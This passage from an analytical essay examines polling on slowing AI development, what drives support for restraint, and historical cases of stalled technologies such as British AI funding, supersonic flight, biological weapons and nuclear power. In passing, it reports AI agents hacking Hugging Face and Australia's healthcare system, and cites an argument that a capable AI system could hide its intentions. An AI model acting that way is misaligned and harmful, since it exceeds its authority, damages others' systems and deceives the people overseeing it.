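The chances of a federal law improved late in the year. The Business Times attributes this to the Democrats' victories in the midterm elections and to growing public concern about security and the economy. Neither would disappear immediately if AI stopped improving. The Democrats would keep their seats until the next election, although Trump could veto any bill they passed.

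### What the polls can and cannot show

The best evidence would be a poll that used the same question before GPT-5, in the months after it, and in late 2026. The available polls use different questions, and none of those on the speed of AI was taken in the months when talk of a stall peaked.

In 2023 YouGov ran two surveys for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank. One asked about the pace of AI development (Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*) and the other about preventing superintelligence (Vox's *AI that’s smarter than humans?*). The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) reports a third survey, conducted a few months before GPT-5 was released. The most recent poll in the table is the Associated Press-NORC poll, conducted between 24 and 28 September 2026.

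| Date | Pollster | Choice put to respondents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | YouGov | Slow AI development down or speed it up | 72% slow down, 8% speed up |
| September 2023 | YouGov | Whether regulation should actively prevent superintelligence | 63% in favour |
| May 2025 | Axios Harris | Get AI right even if progress is slower, or advance quickly despite mistakes | 77% get it right, 23% advance quickly |
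| September 2026 | AP-NORC | Whether AI is developing too fast, about right or too slow | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

The surveys differed in their wording and in whom they interviewed, so their results can't be read as a rise to 77% followed by a fall to 64%. The Axios Harris question made speed unattractive by pairing it with mistakes. The AP-NORC question offered a comfortable middle answer, which more than a quarter of respondents chose. The first survey was limited to voters, while AP-NORC interviewed adults in general.

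One rough adjustment is to count only the people who took a side. In August 2023, 90% of them (72 out of every 80) wanted AI to slow down. In September 2026, 89% (64 out of every 72) thought it was developing too fast. The questions still differ, so this comparison can't rule out a change, but it gives no sign that the rapid progress and incidents of 2026 created the public's preference for a slower pace, which already existed three years earlier.

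Few people want to stop AI completely. CBS News, which surveyed 2,051 adults with YouGov in mid-September 2026, links this reluctance to hopes for medical discoveries and to the belief that America must develop AI faster than China. Support for slowing AI also differs by party. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats but only 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too fast, so a bill to slow it could still fail in a divided Congress.

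Opinion did change on data centres. Respondents had been split evenly three ways, and then a majority opposed them. Lichtenberg reports that Heatmap, Echelon Insights and Gallup all date the change to February and March 2026. The attack on Hugging Face came months later, so it can't have caused the change. Rising electricity bills are a more likely explanation than frontier progress, since 77% of respondents in a later Reuters/Ipsos survey worried about them.

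### Progress or incidents

The simple prediction that support for restraint follows AI progress fits the first period poorly, because two states enacted laws then despite talk of a stall. It fits 2026 better, at least inside the companies. But fast progress coincided with serious incidents that year, and most of the company pauses followed incidents.

Suppose that support for restraint is

S = a + bP + cI + dPI

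where P is 1 if people believe AI is improving fast and 0 if they don't, and I is 1 after a serious incident and 0 otherwise. Here a is the level of support without either, b is the effect of progress alone, c is the effect of an incident alone, and d is any extra effect when they coincide. Late 2025 roughly gives a, and late 2026 gives a + b + c + d. The difference between the two years reveals only the sum of b, c and d.

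Existing models could still cause incidents after AI progress stopped, so the effect of a stop on support for restraint depends on whether incidents or progress itself drives that support. Suppose, hypothetically, that support rose from 30% to 50% and then fell back to 30%. If incidents alone had caused the rise, another incident after the stop could return support to 50%. If the rise had depended on progress, support would stay at 30% even if existing models caused another incident.

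Some evidence suggests that b is small, at least in Washington. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the White House until August 2025, thought frontier models had improved more between April 2024 and April 2025 than between GPT-3 and GPT-4. No incident on the scale of the Hugging Face attack happened in that year, and afterwards Republicans in Congress tried to impose a ten-year ban on state AI laws. However, the government had changed hands in the meantime, and many of the gains were in mathematics and programming, where most people would not notice them. Illinois is evidence against a small b. Its governor signed the state's audit law on 6 July 2026, before news of the Hugging Face attack, so other concerns must have been enough.

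Anthropic's November delay may not have been an effect of progress alone, although no incident prompted it. Amodei had written in September that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it. His argument fits d best, because he feared the same misbehaviour from more capable agents.

Public reactions to resignations are just as hard to interpret. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 with a similar warning, and more than 100 million people or accounts viewed it within days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". Between February and September, AI had improved, agents had hacked Hugging Face and opposition to data centres had hardened, and any of these might explain the larger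 audience. Lichtenberg also suggests an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can start almost by chance, so the size of Coxon's audience is weak evidence for any one of these causes.

Researchers could separate the effects of capability gains and serious incidents by randomly assigning people to read about a large gain in AI capability, a serious incident, both or neither, and then asking everyone the same question about a pause. With 1,000 people in each group, the difference between two groups would be accurate to within about 4 percentage points, and the estimate of any extra effect from reading about both would be accurate to within about 6. Reading one article is a weak substitute for months of news, so researchers could also repeat a poll with fixed wording and compare changes in support after incidents with changes after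 major releases that caused no trouble.

Comparing countries might also help separate the effect of incidents from the effect of AI progress. Sanders said that Australia's prime minister revealed in September that an OpenAI agent had hacked the country's healthcare system. Australians and New Zealanders have seen the same progress in AI, but the attack affected Australia directly. If support for restraint rose more in Australia than in New Zealand, that would be evidence that incidents increase support. The difference would probably understate the effect, because New Zealanders read about the attack too.

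The dates on which politicians sponsor bills are more informative than their speeches. The superintelligence bill has too few House co-sponsors to show a pattern, but a new version in January would give researchers new names and dates to compare with model releases and incidents. The most useful case would be a serious incident during a long gap between record-breaking models, when many people again believed that progress had stalled.

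## What happened to technologies that stopped advancing

Two assumptions behind the predictions about politics after a stop can be checked against history. Leicht's warning about complacency depends on institutions losing interest in a technology when it stops improving. The hope that rivals with little to gain would agree to a pause depends on a technology being easy to restrict when people expect little from it. The histories of AI, supersonic airliners, biological weapons and nuclear power offer some evidence on both.

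Four cases are too few to show how often either claim holds, especially when people remember them because of how they turned out. Even in a random sample of four stalled technologies, if governments had lost interest in three, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 99%. The cases are more useful for showing the order of events and who wanted them to happen.

### British AI after the Lighthill report

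In the 1960s British universities set up several major AI research centres with government funding from the Science Research Council. By the 1970s many early promises had not been fulfilled and researchers were quarrelling over the aims of the field, according to the House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Committee's 2018 report *AI in the UK*. The council's chairman, Brian Flowers, asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician from outside the field, for an independent opinion.

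The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) contains Lighthill's survey and replies from other scientists. Lighthill saw respectable though disappointing progress in industrial automation and in computer models of the brain. He was much harsher about the work meant to connect the two, which centred on building general-purpose robots. He blamed a "combinatorial explosion", in which the number of ways to combine the pieces of a program's knowledge grows far faster than the knowledge itself. Programs therefore worked only when people had supplied detailed knowledge of a narrow subject, and a general-purpose program seemed to him "as remote as ever". After 25 years of work, the best chess programs played like experienced amateurs at English county clubs.

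Lighthill did not claim that progress had stopped. He praised a recent program by Terry Winograd that could follow English instructions about coloured blocks, and he expected substantial advances in automation and brain research by the end of the century. He made no costed recommendations, but he predicted that robot research would lose its prestige and eventually its funding if it continued to fail. Leicht expects something close to this from a plateau.

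AI funding collapsed quickly. Michie (1990), in *Lighthill 17 years on*, recalls that FREDDY, his department's robot project at Edinburgh, ended in February 1973, two months before the Lighthill report was published. He says the loss of funding forced young researchers to move abroad. Michie had lost more than most, so he is hardly neutral, but others at Edinburgh give similar accounts. Williams (2024) says the university's AI department had only four academic staff by 1979. Bundy (2019), in *The Lighthill Report on Artificial Intelligence*, blames the report for drastic cuts in Britain and around the world.

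Lighthill's influence is harder to establish than the decline itself. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, shows that the research council steered him in advance, quite strongly according to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025). Some officials therefore seem to have had doubts before he wrote his report. Yet Michie points out that the council's own computing committee had just recommended more support for machine intelligence, so Lighthill may have made the difference. American officials were also disillusioned, and around the same time they ended a large military programme on speech understanding, according to *AI Winter Sets In*. Nobody can say how far British funding fell, because the House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Committee found that governments had apparently kept no systematic records of their spending on AI.

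This case supports the claim that institutions lose interest, and shows that disappointment can be enough even without a stop. But academic AI in Britain depended heavily on one public funder. Today's frontier developers are funded by revenue and private investment, so investors would have to lose confidence before research suffered as badly. Few people used AI in 1973, so regulators had nothing to oversee, but existing systems would stay in wide use if progress stopped now.

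### How competition with Japan brought the money back

In 1982 Japan launched its Fifth Generation programme to build computers that could solve problems on their own. British companies were alarmed and asked their government to respond. On 28 April 1983, according to Hansard (1983), the official record of Parliament, ministers announced the Alvey Programme, named after the telecommunications executive who had led the inquiry. It would cost about £350 million over five years. Companies would do £300 million of the research and pay for half of it. The government would pay for the other half and for £50 million of university research, a total of £200 million. AI was one of four research areas that shared the money. By July 1985, the government had allocated £133 million to 192 projects (Hansard, 1985).

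Lighthill's verdict still influenced what researchers could propose. Georghiou, who helped to evaluate the programme, explains in *To every thing there is a season* (2018) that leading AI academics invented the name "intelligent knowledge-based systems" to avoid the stigma. Michie adds that machine learning, in which programs improve from examples, did not fit easily under the new label. Frontier models now depend on machine learning. Official disfavour can therefore affect which ideas get support long after funding returns.

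The programme met most of its technical aims, but British companies did little to turn the results into products. One project had to use British hardware that one person considered far worse than the American hardware available. The government later rejected a follow-up programme, and a second AI winter lasted until the early 1990s.

By then the commercial market was in trouble too. Companies had bought expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists, and many ran on expensive computers built for the programming language Lisp. *AI Winter Sets In* recounts that cheaper personal computers destroyed the market for those machines in the late 1980s. The programs themselves also had a weakness, because developers often built them by interviewing specialists, and Michie explains that skilled people can't put much of what they know into words.

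Japan's programme ended in 1992 well short of its most ambitious goals. Britain had restored funding in response to Japan's announcement, before anyone knew whether the programme would work. The same could happen after a stop in AI progress. If China or the United States announced a huge project to restart progress, the other might respond with its own funding even though neither had a better model. That would undermine the hope that rivals who expect little from AI will agree to leave it alone.

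### Whether anyone proposed a pause

Low expectations did not lead to a campaign to ban AI in the 1970s. Some scientists told Lighthill in 1972 that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000, but he treated this as another inflated prediction. His survey did not propose a legal ban. He objected to general-purpose robotics as a poor use of research money, although the title of WeAreSTS's podcast episode *Should Research into Artificial Intelligence Be Stopped?* claims that he answered "yes" to its question. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worried about how people would use computers and argued in 1976 that certain tasks, such as psychotherapy, should not be handed to them.

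When ministers presented the Alvey Programme in the House of Lords, members complained that the government had taken eight months to respond to the inquiry and would spend £34 million less than it had recommended. None asked for limits on what researchers could build.

A funder who expects nothing from a technology can stop paying for it, which is easier than passing a law. This fits the earlier model of a joint pause, in which hopes and fears can both become too small to justify negotiations. The comparison with a stop now is imperfect because almost nobody feared the AI of 1973. Existing frontier models already worry governments, so some demand for restrictions would remain even if research lost its funding.

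### Supersonic airliners

The OECD paper's analogy for a stall is passenger aircraft, most of which still cruise at about the speed of 1960s jets. Governments tried to build faster ones. The United States began a supersonic airliner programme in 1963, while Britain and France were developing Concorde together.

The obstacle ordinary people noticed was the sonic boom, the loud noise an aircraft makes along its whole path when it flies faster than sound. In 1964 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had military jets make about eight booms a day over Oklahoma City for six months. About a quarter of the residents interviewed said they could not learn to live with the booms. Campaigners organised against the supersonic airliner, and planners increasingly assumed that it could fly at full speed only over oceans.

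| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 1968 | Congress tells the FAA to control sonic booms |
| April 1970 | The FAA proposes banning civil supersonic flight over land |
| March 1971 | Congress ends funding for the American airliner |
| January 1973 | Pan Am and TWA give up their options to buy Concorde |
| March 1973 | The FAA issues the ban, which takes effect in April |
| January 1976 | Concorde enters passenger service |
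| June 2025 | President Trump orders the FAA to repeal the ban |

The American supersonic airliner was cancelled two years before the ban on supersonic flights over land. The Senate voted 51 to 46 to end its funding, and opponents cited cost, noise and possible damage to the atmosphere. But the prospect of a ban had already reduced the number of profitable routes, so the restriction contributed to the airliner's commercial failure before it became law.

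Bans on supersonic flight over land were probably not the main reason supersonic airliners stopped advancing. Concorde could still cross the Atlantic at full speed, yet only the British and French national airlines bought it because it burned so much fuel for each passenger. The Soviet Union let its own supersonic airliner fly over land and ended passenger service after seven months.

By 1973 no American manufacturer had a supersonic airliner to sell, so the ban cost the domestic industry very little, and for decades few companies had a strong reason to seek repeal. The ban came under serious pressure once start-ups hoped to make money from supersonic flight. In January 2025 a test aircraft from one of them, Boom Supersonic, flew faster than sound without an audible boom reaching the ground. Less than five months later, President Trump ordered the FAA to replace the 52-year-old ban with a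 noise standard.

The FAA's ban on supersonic flight over land is good evidence that a technology with poor prospects is easy to restrict. After a stop in AI progress, companies would similarly have little to lose from a pause on development, since it would take away only products they didn't know how to make. The comparison is weaker on enforcement, because anyone under the flight path can hear a sonic boom, whereas a developer could hide a training run. The FAA also left companies free to design faster aircraft, so its ban was more like a limit on using AI than a pause on developing it.

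Aviation is evidence against the other claim, that institutions lose interest when progress ends. In 1990 Congress required airlines to retire or modify their noisiest large jets by the end of 1999, decades after airliners had stopped getting faster. Regulators and manufacturers also kept making flying safer. People still flew, so crashes and noise still mattered to voters. After a stop in AI progress, the policies Narayanan and Kapoor prefer would have the same source of support because they concern how people use AI, but research into controlling hypothetical future models would not.

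### Biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons and ended the American programme to develop them for attack. An important reason was that they were expected to have little military value. Infections take days to develop, wind can carry germs in the wrong direction, and an outbreak might reach the attacker's own troops. The United States also had nuclear weapons, so it needed no other means of deterring a major attack. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the government, argued that it would be foolish to pioneer a cheap weapon that poorer countries could copy.

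Fear also mattered. Nixon warned that biological weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences". His government expected little benefit from them but could imagine a terrible outcome. In the earlier model, that combination made a joint pause worthwhile.

The technology was still advancing, however. American trials over the Pacific in the 1960s had suggested that germs released from aircraft could affect very large areas, and the military chiefs wanted to keep the option of using them. The United States seemed able to do without the weapons mainly because it had an alternative. A government that gave up better AI after a stop might have no such substitute if a rival later made a breakthrough.

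The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. It bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it does not provide for routine inspections. Governments that saw little military use for the weapons were more willing to accept a treaty without a way to check whether others complied.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its weapons programme. It hid much of the work inside Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to make civilian medicines and vaccines. Genetic engineering had just emerged, and Soviet scientists saw a chance to use it to create more effective weapons. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the military's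 responsibility only in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

Later attempts to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention failed, most notably in 2001, when the United States rejected a draft agreement. The convention had no permanent support staff until 2006, when it got a staff of three. This case fits the claim about declining interest better than aviation does, because people don't encounter biological weapons in daily life and governments can neglect the treaty for years without the public noticing.

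The danger for AI is that states would agree to a pause without inspections during a stop, because so little seemed to be at stake. A new method could then give one of them a reason to cheat. Negotiators could reduce this risk by insisting on inspections from the beginning, while governments had few valuable secrets to protect. They would also have an advantage that the negotiators of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention lacked, because large collections of AI chips are easier to find than a laboratory that can switch between vaccines and weapons, although efficiency gains would erode this advantage.

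Commercial interests make the AI case harder. No company relied on sales of biological weapons to the public, so Nixon could end the programme without fighting an industry. AI developers would probably still have revenue to spend on lobbying.

### Nuclear power

Restriction may have caused much of the stagnation in the American nuclear industry. In 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission expected nuclear power to supply more than half of the country's electricity by 2000. Its share has been about 20% since the late 1980s, and no utility began building a new plant between 1978 and 2013.

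Critics blame regulators for repeatedly adding safety requirements, sometimes to half-built plants, until new nuclear reactors cost too much. Regulation is only part of the explanation. Utilities were already cancelling orders before the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979, because electricity demand was growing more slowly and borrowing had become expensive.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, founded in 1975, remained active after construction stopped because it still had dozens of reactors to supervise. The rules also changed in 2024, when Congress passed a law to speed up licensing as data centres were increasing demand for electricity. As with supersonic flight, pressure to loosen restrictions grew when more people expected to benefit.

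A stall in AI could have similarly mixed causes. If models stopped improving after governments introduced strict testing rules, companies would blame the rules and their supporters would blame technical limits. Both might be partly right. The nuclear case is less informative about how well governments could enforce a halt, because a reactor takes years to build at a fixed site and needs a licence before it can operate, whereas a developer can change an AI model in days and copy it almost for free.

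### When a temporary halt becomes indefinite

Matthew Barnett argued in 2023 that a temporary pause on AI could last much longer than its supporters intended. He estimated a 10% to 50% chance of an indefinite pause, which he defined as legal restrictions with no fixed end date that delay advanced AI by more than ten years. He opposed such a pause, partly because it would postpone economic growth and medical advances.

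He divided past moratoriums into those that governments or scientists soon lifted and those that became lasting bans. The table gives two of his examples of each kind and what happened after each.

| Moratorium | Matthew Barnett's classification | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Some genetic engineering experiments, 1974 | Soon lifted | Scientists agreed on safety precautions in 1975 and resumed |
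| US funding for research that makes some viruses more dangerous, 2014 | Soon lifted | The government lifted it in 2017 but ordered a new pause in 2025 |
| Nuclear tests, 1958 | Became lasting | The Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961; a 1963 treaty banned tests above ground and under water |
| Older German nuclear reactors, 2011 | Became lasting | A three-month halt led to a phase-out; the last plants closed in 2023 |

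He gave several reasons why an AI pause might follow the German pattern. Developers might never be able to prove that a new system was safe, since a capable system could hide its intentions. People who feared for their jobs might want to keep a pause that others had introduced for safety. Governments might also hesitate to lift it because of the overhang that had built up in the meantime.

His examples are better evidence that an indefinite pause is possible than of how likely it is. The nuclear test moratorium collapsed before the treaty, so the lasting ban was a new political achievement. Germany already had a strong anti-nuclear movement and had decided on a phase-out years before the Fukushima accident, although a later government had postponed it. The three-month halt after the accident helped opponents win back the phase-out. In genetic engineering, by contrast, the scientists who had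 called for the halt wanted to resume their work and could agree on precautions that would let them do so.

These cases suggest that the length of a moratorium depends heavily on who wants it to end. During a stop in AI progress, no company would have a better model waiting for release, so a pause could last for years without much opposition. It could become indefinite because nobody made repealing it a priority, as happened with supersonic flight.

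Matthew Barnett also thought that enforcing a pause for more than a few decades would probably require a world government with intrusive surveillance. The American ban on supersonic flight over land lasted half a century without such a government, but few countries stood to gain much by departing from it. The first country to build much better AI after a breakthrough might gain a great deal. A pause adopted during a stop could therefore last for decades while there was no progress to restrain, then face its first serious opposition when a developer found a way to make progress again.
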